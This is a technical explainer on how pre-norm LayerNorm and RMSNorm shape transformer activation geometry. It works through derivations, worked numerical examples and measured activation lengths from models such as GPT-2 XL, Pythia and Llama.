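# How pre-norm LayerNorm and RMSNorm shape transformer activation geometry

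## The pre-norm transformer and where its activations are measured

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. As it runs, it holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, and they change from step to step, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Activation geometry describes the vectors' lengths, their directions, and how the vectors of different tokens lie relative to one another. Much of it depends on normalization, an operation that takes little compute and rescales a vector to a standard size. The two main versions are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Most models use one of them in an arrangement called pre-norm, which normalizes the input to each computing step but not the running total that the steps build up.

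### The residual stream

Every token's vector has the same number of coordinates, d, which is the model's width. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of widths from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The first vector is the token's embedding, taken from a lookup table. A stack of layers then updates this vector. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and therefore 64 blocks.

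Blocks add to the vector rather than replacing it. Let $x_l$ be a token's vector just before block $l$, and $F_l$ the computation inside that block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, unroll the additions of a pre-norm model into one sum, which for a single token (and leaving out the other tokens that attention uses) is

$$x_{l+1} = x_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{l} F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(x_j))$$

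At any depth, the vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream; its value at one depth is the residual vector. A block's output stays in the sum until a later block cancels it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. They ignored normalization for most of their analysis, reasoning that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. The geometry of pre-norm models starts with this scaling, which differs between tokens and between blocks.

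### Where the normalization sits

Pre-norm normalizes only the copy of the residual vector that enters a block:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l))$$

The original transformer of 2017 used post-norm, which normalizes the sum after each addition:

$$x_{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}(x_l + F_l(x_l))$$

A post-norm model therefore resets the residual vector after every block. Nothing does so in a pre-norm model, and the stream is free to grow with depth. Output normalization keeps the pre-norm step and adds another one on the block's output:

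$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{Norm}(F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)))$$

*Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) named this design, which Google's Gemma 2 uses. Each block adds a vector of controlled size, but the sum is not normalized between blocks. *Peri-LN* also puts OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in this family, which is a bit loose because OLMo 2 normalizes only the block's output. Sebastian Raschka describes its RMSNorm placement as similar to post-norm. The update is $x + \mathrm{Norm}(F(x))$, so an OLMo 2 block receives the raw residual vector, and claims about normalized block inputs don't apply to it.

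Pre-norm replaced post-norm mainly because post-norm transformers are hard to train. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* that a post-norm transformer has large gradients near its output at initialization. They used a mean-field calculation, a statistical approximation for networks with random weights. These gradients make training unstable if the learning rate starts high, so practitioners have to start with a tiny rate and raise it slowly, which is called warm-up. On a German-to-English translation task, their post-norm model scored about 34 BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-norm gradients were well-behaved from the start, so practitioners could drop the warm-up.

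A one-line derivative shows part of the reason. As *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) writes it, the derivative of a pre-norm block's result with respect to its incoming residual vector is

$$\frac{\partial x_{l+1}}{\partial x_l} = I + \frac{\partial F_l}{\partial x_l}$$

where the derivative of $F_l$ includes the normalization. The identity matrix $I$ gives the training signal a direct way back through the addition, whatever the block does.

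Pre-norm improved reliability more than quality. In 15 settings tested in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020), pre-norm always converged, while post-norm diverged in 7 but did better than pre-norm in 7 of the other 8. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which compares over 1,500 configurations of models with 4 to 134 million parameters, still found post-norm "harder to tune at every turn".

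Pre-norm has remained the default since, in models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Exceptions include Gemma, OLMo 2 and hybrids such as Mix-LN, which uses post-norm in the lower layers and pre-norm in the upper ones. Some designs from 2025 and 2026 alter the residual stream itself, so the unrolled sum above does not describe them. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) lists hyper-connections, which run several parallel streams, and attention residuals, which replace the plain sum with a learned combination of earlier outputs.

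### LayerNorm and RMSNorm, coordinate by coordinate

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed subtracting the mean of a vector's coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. Applied to a vector $x$ with coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_d$ (here the subscript counts coordinates, not blocks), the operation is

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b_i, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_j - \mu)^2$$

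The gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are learned vectors with one number per coordinate, and all tokens share them. LayerNorm computes the mean and the standard deviation separately from each token's vector. The small positive constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when all coordinates of a vector are equal. The 2016 equations omit it, but *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) includes it under the square root.

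Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the division was doing the useful work and the subtraction could go. Their version divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

RMSNorm usually has no bias. When the mean of $x$ is zero, it gives the same result as LayerNorm without a bias. In tests, mostly on pre-LLM architectures, RMSNorm was comparable in quality to LayerNorm and reduced running time by 7 to 64 percent. Sebastian Raschka calls it a common default in decoder-only language models, which generate text from left to right. But *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) argues that because RMSNorm leaves the mean unconstrained, its output range can be less stable and activations can vary more across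 layers.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm give different results for the vector $x = (7, 7, -1, -1)$, with every gain set to 1, no bias, and negligible $\epsilon$. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 4, so LayerNorm returns $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm returns $(1.4, 1.4, -0.2, -0.2)$. Doubling $x$ changes neither result.

Pre-norm models rely on that last property, invariance to the scale of the incoming vector. Ba and colleagues instead placed the operation after a weight matrix, mostly in recurrent networks, where it also cancels any rescaling of the whole matrix. They pointed out that normalizing the input before the weights, as pre-norm transformers do, loses this extra invariance. If a block's first weight matrix is doubled, its product with the normalized block input doubles too.

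### Three places to measure

"The activations" of a pre-norm model can mean three different vectors, and papers do not always make clear which one they measured.

| Vector | Formula | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector | $x$ | Free |
| Standardized vector | $\hat{x}$: the result of LayerNorm or RMSNorm before gain and bias | $\sqrt{d}$, apart from $\epsilon$ |
| Block input | $g \odot \hat{x} + b$ (with $b = 0$ in most RMSNorm models) | Depends on the direction of $\hat{x}$ |

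The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The common claim that normalized activations lie on a sphere is exact for the standardized vector, with the same small reservation about $\epsilon$. Both results in the example above have length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. The claim is generally false for the block input, because the gain stretches some coordinates more than others. For example, the residual vectors $(7, 7, -1, -1)$ and $(-1, 7, 7, -1)$ have equal length, but RMSNorm with a gain of $(2, 1, 1, 1)$ turns them into block inputs of length 3.1 and 2.0. Pre-norm does not constrain the residual vector, so if residual vectors had similar lengths in some model, that would be a finding about the model.

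Gains in trained models are not close to uniform, either. Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 pre-trained models from 9 families and found that the gain vectors grow with depth and change direction, most clearly at the feed-forward blocks, so the stretching differs from layer to layer.

A linear map follows every normalization, so one can multiply the gain into the next weight matrix and drop it from the normalization without changing the model's output. Sun and colleagues omit the gain from their formulas for this reason. After this folding, the block input is the standardized vector, which does lie on the sphere. The measured lengths of a model's block inputs, and the angles between them, can therefore depend on where the analyst put the gain.

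After the last block, the model normalizes the residual vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. The same three vectors exist here, with the output matrix in place of the block. Doubling the last residual vector does not change the prediction. The practical reason for this final normalization, according to Jiang and colleagues, is that the last residual vector has accumulated the output of every block and usually has a high variance.

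### Lengths, angles and what chance would give

The norm of a vector is its ordinary Euclidean length, $\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2}$. To compare directions, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, regardless of their lengths. RMSNorm's division therefore doesn't change the cosine between any two residual stream vectors. Subtracting the mean or applying the gain can change it.

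Three-dimensional intuition is misleading for judging cosines in high dimensions, where two random directions are usually close to perpendicular. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the probability density of the angle $\theta$ between two random directions in $d$ dimensions as proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$. In the plane ($d = 2$), every angle from 0 to 180 degrees is equally likely. As $d$ grows, the distribution concentrates around 90 degrees and approaches a normal curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d-2}$ radians, or about $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 2.5 degrees at $d = 512$ and 0.9 degrees at $d = 4096$. The distribution is the same if one of the directions is fixed in advance, since the sphere looks the same from every point on it.

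At $d = 4096$, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, with a cosine typically around 0.016 in size. Even a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from the mean of zero expected by chance.

This baseline applies to the choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and RMSNorm does not. Subtracting the mean removes a vector's component along the uniform direction, in which all coordinates are equal. A random vector at $d = 4096$ has on average 1/4096 of its squared length in that direction, so the two normalizations would be nearly interchangeable for random vectors. Measurements are needed to determine whether vectors in trained models resemble random ones in this respect. The baseline also assumes that all directions are equally likely. If a few coordinates carry most of a vector's length, the vector behaves as though it had far fewer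 than $d$ dimensions, and the 0.9-degree figure does not apply.

### Kinds of evidence

Some conclusions follow from the formulas alone. A proof that LayerNorm produces vectors of a fixed length holds for any weights, trained or random, so it doesn't show where on the sphere a real model's vectors gather. To find out, researchers run trained models on text and record the vectors' lengths, angles and means. These measurements depend on the text and on which tokens are included, since one odd token can dominate an average. They also don't establish what causes a pattern, because models with the same normalization tend to share many other design choices.

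Training otherwise identical models with different normalizations gives better evidence of what normalization causes. This takes a lot of compute, so most of these models are small, and the comparison is fair only if each variant has a learning rate that suits it. Srivastava and Kanan swept the learning rate separately for every method in models of up to 554 million parameters and extrapolated to 1.3 billion. Researchers can also edit a trained model, such as by deleting the mean subtraction or zeroing one coordinate, and measure how its predictions change. If the predictions stay about as good, the model did not need that part on the text tested. If they become much worse, the result is harder to interpret, because training fitted all the other weights to the removed part, and a model trained without it from the start might have worked well.

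## What the formulas prove about the shape of normalized activations

Much about block inputs follows from the definitions of LayerNorm and RMSNorm alone. The short derivations are easiest to follow if we leave out the gain, the bias and the small constant $\epsilon$ at first.

### RMSNorm keeps only the direction

The root mean square of a vector's coordinates equals its length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Dividing $x$ by it gives the standardized vector

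$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\|x\|/\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

The fraction on the right is the unit vector in the direction of $x$, so RMSNorm keeps the direction and sets the length to $\sqrt{d}$. It maps every vector on a ray from the origin to the point where that ray crosses the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this a radial projection and notes that the crossing point is the point on the sphere nearest to $x$.

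For $x = (3, 1, -1, 5)$, the length is 6 and $\sqrt{d}$ is 2, so RMSNorm divides by $6/2 = 3$ and returns $(1, 0.333, -0.333, 1.667)$, which has length 2. Multiplying $x$ by 10 raises the divisor to 30, so the output stays the same.

The dimension of a sphere is the number of coordinates needed to fix a point on its surface. A globe sits in three-dimensional space, but its surface has dimension 2 because latitude and longitude are enough to fix a point. Similarly, RMSNorm's sphere in $d$-dimensional space has dimension $d-1$, and the one number missing from the standardized vector is the length of $x$.

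### LayerNorm removes the mean first

Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the vector of $d$ ones, which points in the uniform direction. The mean of the coordinates is $\mu = \mathbf{1}^\top x/d$, and subtracting it from every coordinate amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix:

$$x - \mu\mathbf{1} = Px, \qquad P = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

This matrix sends $\mathbf{1}$ to zero and leaves any vector with zero mean unchanged. It is the orthogonal projection onto the hyperplane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. The standard deviation is $\|Px\|/\sqrt{d}$, so

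$$\hat{x} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{Px}{\|Px\|}$$

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) splits LayerNorm into these two steps, projection and scaling. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) restates them as removing the component along the uniform direction, rescaling the rest to length 1, and multiplying by $\sqrt{d}$.

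In the example, the mean is 2, the centred vector is $(1, -1, -3, 3)$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5}$. LayerNorm returns $(0.447, -0.447, -1.342, 1.342)$, which again has length 2. Its outputs lie where the sphere meets a hyperplane through the centre. This intersection is a sphere of dimension $d-2$, which is a circle when $d = 3$. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) describes the same set of points as a hypersphere of $d-1$ dimensions, apparently counting the dimensions of the hyperplane that contains it.

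LayerNorm thus discards two numbers per token, the mean and the length of the centred vector. Adding 10 to every coordinate of the example doesn't change LayerNorm's output, but RMSNorm would now return $(1.07, 0.90, 0.74, 1.23)$, much closer to the uniform direction. As Gupta and colleagues point out, the gain and bias can't restore the lost numbers, because all tokens share the same gain and bias while the mean and length differ from token to token. In a pre-norm model, only the block's input loses this information, since the residual stream still holds the original $x$.

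For the original $x$, the LayerNorm and RMSNorm results are 42 degrees apart. The cosine of the angle between them is $\|Px\|/\|x\|$, which is low because 44 percent of the squared length of $x$ lies in the uniform direction. For a random vector at $d = 4096$, they would typically be less than a degree apart.

### The gain makes an ellipsoid and tilts LayerNorm's hyperplane

The gain multiplies coordinate $i$ of the standardized vector by $g_i$. Call the result $y$. If no gain is zero, then $\hat{x}_i = y_i/g_i$, and the equation of the sphere becomes

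$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\frac{y_i}{g_i}\right)^2 = d$$

This describes an ellipsoid. For RMSNorm, its semi-axes lie along the coordinate axes and have lengths $\sqrt{d}\,|g_i|$. At $d = 4$, a gain of $(2, 1, 1, 0.5)$ gives semi-axes of 4, 2, 2 and 1. It moves the example's RMSNorm result to $(2, 0.333, -0.333, 0.833)$, which has length 2.22. Other residual vectors can produce any length from 1 to 4.

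LayerNorm's outputs satisfy a second equation. The coordinates of $\hat{x}$ sum to zero, so after the gain

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i}{g_i} = 0$$

The block inputs still lie in a hyperplane through the origin, but the direction perpendicular to it is now $(1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_d)$ instead of the uniform direction. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) works out this tilt. The LayerNorm result of the example becomes $(0.894, -0.447, -1.342, 0.671)$, whose coordinates sum to −0.224. So a block input in a LayerNorm model usually has a nonzero mean even before the bias is added, and measuring one doesn't indicate an error.

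The tilted hyperplane intersects the ellipsoid in a smaller ellipsoid with one fewer dimension. The smaller ellipsoid's axes need not line up with the coordinate axes. Riechers computes its semi-axis lengths as $\sqrt{d\zeta}$ for each nonzero eigenvalue $\zeta$ of $PG^2P$, where $G$ is the diagonal matrix of gains. The gain above gives semi-axes of 3.58, 2 and 1.40, so LayerNorm's block inputs vary a little less in length than RMSNorm's.

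Zhang and colleagues prove that, when no gain is zero, the surface is a round sphere only if all the gains have the same absolute value. For LayerNorm, the proof requires $d \geq 3$. The gains typically all start at 1, but training generally makes their absolute values differ. A gain of exactly zero flattens the ellipsoid, so the block receives the same value in that coordinate for every token.

The bias shifts the whole ellipsoid away from the origin by $b$. If the bias is large enough, all block inputs point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine similarities are close to 1 however different the standardized vectors are.

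### Short vectors fall inside the sphere

With $\epsilon$ back in the formula, RMSNorm's standardized vector has length

$$\|\hat{x}\| = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1 + d\epsilon/\|x\|^2}}$$

which is always below $\sqrt{d}$. Riechers gives the LayerNorm version, with $\|Px\|$ in place of $\|x\|$, and concludes that the outputs lie inside the ellipsoid, most of them very close to its surface. The correction becomes large when $\|x\|$ is near $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$ or below it. A common value of $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, the default for LayerNorm in the software library PyTorch and, according to *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), the value in GPT-2 small. At $d = 4096$ this puts the critical length at about 0.2, which a vector reaches if its coordinates are typically around 0.003 in size.

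| Length of $x$ (for $d = 4096$, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$) | Length of $\hat{x}$ as a share of $\sqrt{d}$ |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.8% |
| 0.2 | 70% |
| 2 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 99.995% |

Far below the critical length, RMSNorm hardly normalizes. It multiplies every vector by about $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or 316, so doubling $x$ nearly doubles the output.

Under LayerNorm, a long residual vector can also end up inside the sphere, because the standardized vector depends only on the centred part. A vector of length 100 that is almost parallel to the uniform direction may have a centred part of length 0.2. If all of a vector's coordinates are equal, the standardized vector is zero and the block receives only the bias.

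### How a small change to the residual vector passes through

Earlier blocks influence a later block by adding to the residual vector, so it is useful to know how the standardized vector responds to a small addition. Differentiating $x_i/\|x\|$ with respect to $x_j$ gives $-x_i x_j/\|x\|^3$, plus $1/\|x\|$ if $i = j$. Collected in a matrix, called the Jacobian, the derivatives of RMSNorm are

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|x\|}\left(I - uu^\top\right), \qquad u = \frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

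The matrix in brackets deletes the part of a change that lies along $x$. The sideways part survives, multiplied by $\sqrt{d}/\|x\|$.

In the example this factor is 1/3. Adding $(0.3, 0.1, -0.1, 0.5)$, a tenth of $x$, leaves the standardized vector unchanged. Adding $(0.1, -0.3, 0, 0)$, which is perpendicular to $x$, changes it by about $(0.033, -0.1, 0, 0)$. If $x$ were ten times longer, the same addition would have a tenth of the effect. So if the residual stream grows with depth, a late block must add a longer vector than an early one to turn the stream by the same angle.

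For LayerNorm, the chain rule says to apply RMSNorm's Jacobian to $Px$ and then multiply by $P$. The centred vector is perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$, which simplifies the product to

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|Px\|}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - vv^\top\right), \qquad v = \frac{Px}{\|Px\|}$$

LayerNorm removes changes along both the uniform direction and the centred vector. In the example, the factor in front is 0.447, which is larger than RMSNorm's because the centred vector is shorter than $x$.

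The gain multiplies either Jacobian on the left by the diagonal matrix of gains, as in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025). Because of the constant $\epsilon$, radial changes in the input still have some effect on the output. For RMSNorm, the ratio of the radial response to the sideways response is $d\epsilon/(\|x\|^2 + d\epsilon)$. This ratio is one half at the critical length and about 1 percent at ten times that length.

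Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, use the RMSNorm formula to argue that normalization limits disturbances that the blocks amplify. They computed Jacobians inside DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and found that the feed-forward block in every layer amplifies small changes in the direction it stretches most. The formula supports only part of their argument, because normalization shrinks a change perpendicular to the activation vector $x$ only when $\|x\|$ exceeds $\sqrt{d}$, that is, when the root mean square of the coordinates is above 1. When $\|x\|$ is below $\sqrt{d}$, normalization magnifies the change.

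They also point out that the residual connection carries the radial part of a change forward, although the next block's input does not contain it. A longer residual vector turns less with each later addition, so a purely radial change affects the stream's direction as soon as another block adds to it.

### Which steps the weights can absorb

The linear map at the start of a block can absorb the normalization's bias as well as its gain. If the map's matrix is $W$ and its own bias is $c$, then

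$$W(g \odot \hat{x} + b) + c = \left(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\right)\hat{x} + (Wb + c)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear map of the standardized vector, with new weights $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ and a new bias $Wb + c$. An attention block needs this change in its query, key and value matrices, and a feed-forward block needs it in every matrix that multiplies the block input. *GLF-Q* (2026), a paper on compressing image models, gives the same formulas and leaves $\epsilon$ unchanged.

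Folding turns the ellipsoid of block inputs back into a sphere but leaves the queries, keys, values and residual vectors unchanged.

Once the gains are folded, one can rotate or reflect the entire residual stream of an RMSNorm model without changing its output. An orthogonal matrix $Q$, which represents a rotation or reflection, preserves lengths, so normalizing $Qx$ gives $Q\hat{x}$. One multiplies the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, then undoes the transformation in every matrix that reads from it. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this method to cut rows and columns out of models, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to run them with 4-bit numbers.

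According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), a gain left in place commutes with a general rotation of the residual vectors only if all its entries are equal. LayerNorm's mean subtraction commutes with a rotation only if the rotation maps the uniform direction to itself or its opposite. A rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them but changes their coordinates, so a finding about one particular coordinate depends on the basis in which the model is stored.

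No matrix can absorb the division by length, because it is not linear: doubling $x$ doesn't double $\hat{x}$. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, show that this operation is enough to solve problems that linear maps can't. For example, no straight line separates the class containing $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ from the class containing $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Rotating the points by 45 degrees and setting every second coordinate to 0.5 moves both points of the first class to $(0, 0.5)$ and the others to $(\pm 0.71, 0.5)$. Dividing each vector by its length then gives $(0, 1)$ and $(\pm 0.82, 0.58)$, so the classes can now be separated by their second coordinate.

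A network made only of linear maps and LayerNorm, with three neurons per layer and on the order of $m$ layers, can provably fit any labelling of $m$ samples. The proof uses hand-constructed weights, so it doesn't show whether trained transformers use normalization this way.

### LayerNorm as RMSNorm on a centred stream

Mean subtraction is linear, so the weights can absorb it too, this time at the output of each block. Jiang and colleagues used this to prove that any pre-norm LayerNorm model is equivalent to an RMSNorm model. The proof has four steps, with the gains and biases already folded away.

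1. Every block reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, and so does the final output. LayerNorm gives the same result for $x$ and $x + k\mathbf{1}$, whatever the number $k$. Replacing every residual vector by its centred version $Px$ therefore changes no block's output.
2. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections. The stream stays centred at every depth if the embedding is centred and each block adds a centred vector.
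3. Each block ends with a linear map $y = Wh + c$, where $h$ is the vector computed inside the block. Its centred output is $Py = (PW)h + Pc$. In practice this means subtracting from each column of $W$ its own mean, and doing the same to $c$.
4. The mean of a centred vector is zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm now agree exactly, including $\epsilon$.

Suppose a block adds $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ to the example's residual vector. The sum is $(7, 1, -1, 5)$, which LayerNorm centres to $(4, -2, -4, 2)$ before dividing. In the converted model, the residual vector is $(1, -1, -3, 3)$ and the block adds $(3, -1, -1, -1)$. The sum is already $(4, -2, -4, 2)$, so RMSNorm only divides.

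Jiang and colleagues note that their converted models differ from models like Llama, which use RMSNorm without any centring. A Llama residual vector may have a component in the uniform direction, which the blocks can use, so the conversion can't be reversed at the same width. But one extra coordinate is enough. Ni and colleagues prove that LayerNorm in $d$ dimensions, with suitable linear maps before and after it, can reproduce the spherical projection in $d-1$ dimensions. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues point out that a LayerNorm model of width $d$ needs only $d-1$ numbers per residual vector, because the last coordinate of a centred vector is minus the sum of the others. The difference between what LayerNorm and RMSNorm models can compute therefore amounts to one dimension out of thousands.

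This result concerns the function a model computes, and training can still differ. Jiang and colleagues warn that gradient descent on the converted weights might converge differently, so during training they update the original weights and recompute the centred ones from them. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some numbers during training, also breaks the zero mean if it acts on a block's output, so the model must then centre that output explicitly.

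*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* describes a similar problem when a converted model is fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. In the original LayerNorm model, any part of an update that writes along the uniform direction has no effect, but in the converted model it affects every later RMSNorm. LoRA can therefore reach different functions from two models that start out equivalent.

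Jiang and colleagues measured a modest practical gain, a 1 to 10 percent reduction in running time. In GPT-3-style models of the XL size and above, normalization already took under 1 percent of inference time. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* gives an exact replacement for LayerNorm in the general case where it directly follows a linear layer.

### What equal lengths do for attention

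An attention block scores each available token by the dot product of a query, computed from the current token, and a key, computed from the token being scored. Brody and colleagues fold both weight matrices into the query, so the key is the standardized vector $k_i$ of token $i$, and the token's score is $q \cdot k_i$.

Their argument turns on the convex hull of a set of points, which contains all weighted averages of those points. Suppose one key lies in the hull of the others, so that $k_n = \sum_i w_i k_i$ with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

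$$q \cdot k_n = \sum_i w_i\,(q \cdot k_i) \leq \max_i\,(q \cdot k_i)$$

An average can't exceed the largest of its terms, so no query can rank $k_n$ strictly first. Brody and colleagues call such a key "unselectable".

When all keys lie on a sphere, any key $k_n$ that differs from the others gets the highest score for some query. The query $q = k_n$ gives $k_n$ a score of $d$, and gives any other key $d$ times the cosine of the angle between that key and $k_n$, which is less than $d$. This argument requires only that the keys have equal length, so it also applies to RMSNorm. The result still holds with a bias and any gain that has no zeros, because stretching and shifting the whole set of points can't move one of them into the convex hull of the rest.

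Brody and colleagues measured how often keys become unselectable without scaling by training two small language models on Wikipedia, one with LayerNorm's scaling step and one without. Both followed GPT-2's design but had 4 layers and a width of only 8. Between 32 and 51 percent of the keys in each layer were unselectable in the model without scaling, and none were in the model with it, as the geometry guarantees. The model without scaling also had higher training and test losses, but this is weak evidence that unselectable keys do harm, since removing the scaling changes the lengths of all block inputs and could hurt training in other ways.

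The main reason not to generalize from these percentages is the small width. With hundreds of points in only 8 dimensions, a point can easily fall inside the convex hull of the others. Brody and colleagues expect the problem to be rarer in wide models, and say the effects they found are mostly visible in small ones.

Equal key lengths remove one obstacle to selecting a key, but they don't ensure that a given attention head can select it. The proof assumes that the query can point in any direction, but a head compares queries and keys in a space of $k$ dimensions, usually far fewer than $d$. Molina notes that the combined query-key matrix therefore has low rank. This restricts the queries that a head can form, so it may be unable to select some keys that lie on a sphere in the full space. For example, $(2, 0, 0)$, $(-2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$ all have length 2. A head that uses only the first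 two coordinates gets $(2, 0)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, and it can't select the third key because that key is now halfway between the other two.

LayerNorm's other step, the projection, makes it easy for an attention head to attend to all tokens equally. All standardized vectors are perpendicular to the uniform direction, so a query in that direction gives every key the same score, zero. To test whether models use this property, Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, again of width 8, to name the most frequent token type in a sequence of 50 tokens, a task that averaging solves. With the projection, the model learned queries close to the uniform direction. Over ten runs of each version, the model without the projection also learned the task but needed three times as many steps.

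The experiment shows faster learning but not a new ability. Brody and colleagues acknowledge that a linear layer before the normalization could do the same projection, and they suspect that wider models find other solutions. Molina's observation provides one such solution, because a low-rank query-key matrix maps some inputs to a zero query, which gives all keys the same score with or without LayerNorm.

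### Where on the surface the vectors sit

These formulas hold whether a model gives every token nearly the same standardized vector or spreads its tokens evenly in all directions. The conversion to RMSNorm works for residual vectors with any mean, so we can't use it to infer how large the mean is. Nor can we use the formulas to determine how often, if ever, residual vectors are short enough for $\epsilon$ to matter or so dominated by one coordinate that they all land near the same two points. To see where real vectors lie, Gupta and colleagues ran seven language models on a million tokens of Wikipedia.

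## Measured lengths, rotations and mean components before and after normalization

Gupta and colleagues recorded every token's vector just before and after each normalization. Five of their models use LayerNorm, and the two Llama models use RMSNorm. The recordings took up about 2 terabytes for GPT-2 XL and 4 terabytes for Llama-3-8B, so the researchers tested no models above 8 billion parameters.

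### Lengths before and after

The table gives average lengths across all layers, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. GPT-J has only one normalization per layer.

| Model (release) | Residual vector | Attention block input | Feed-forward block input | $\sqrt{d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 237 ± 37 | 21.4 ± 0.5 | 23.8 ± 0.5 | 40 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B (2021) | 812 ± 40 | 6.7 ± 0.3 | 13.8 ± 0.5 | 45 |
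| GPT-J 6B (2021) | 111 ± 30 | 49.4 ± 1.3 | – | 64 |
| Pythia-1.4B (2023) | 78 ± 13 | 46.0 ± 1.1 | 35.7 ± 1.1 | 45 |
| Pythia-6.9B (2023) | 216 ± 25 | 79.7 ± 1.6 | 42.2 ± 1.0 | 64 |
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 44 ± 20 | 26.2 ± 0.6 | 17.3 ± 0.4 | 64 |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 12.1 ± 3.2 | 29.5 ± 0.6 | 21.3 ± 0.5 | 64 |

The length of residual vectors varies between models, and Llama-3-8B's are so short that normalization lengthens them. The division multiplies a small change perpendicular to the vector by $\sqrt{d}/\|x\|$. This factor is 5.3 for an average Llama-3-8B vector, so the change grows, and 0.3 for an average Pythia-6.9B vector, so it shrinks. The constant $\epsilon$ has little effect at these lengths, because even the average Llama-3-8B vector is 60 times longer than the critical length of about 0.2. These averages cover all layers, though, so vectors in the first few could be shorter and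 $\epsilon$ could matter more there.

After normalization, the vectors lie in a thin shell, with lengths that vary by about 2 percent in most of the models and by 4 percent at most. The captions describe these figures only as "across all layers", but the spread is probably among tokens within a layer, because gains differ between layers and pooling all the vectors would have given much more than 2 percent.

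The gain (together with the bias, in the LayerNorm models) rescales the standardized vectors, so the shell's radius is between 0.15 and 1.24 times $\sqrt{d}$. Gupta and colleagues describe this last step as changing the lengths "marginally", but their own measurements show that in GPT-Neo it shrinks the vectors entering the attention block from length 45 to 6.7.

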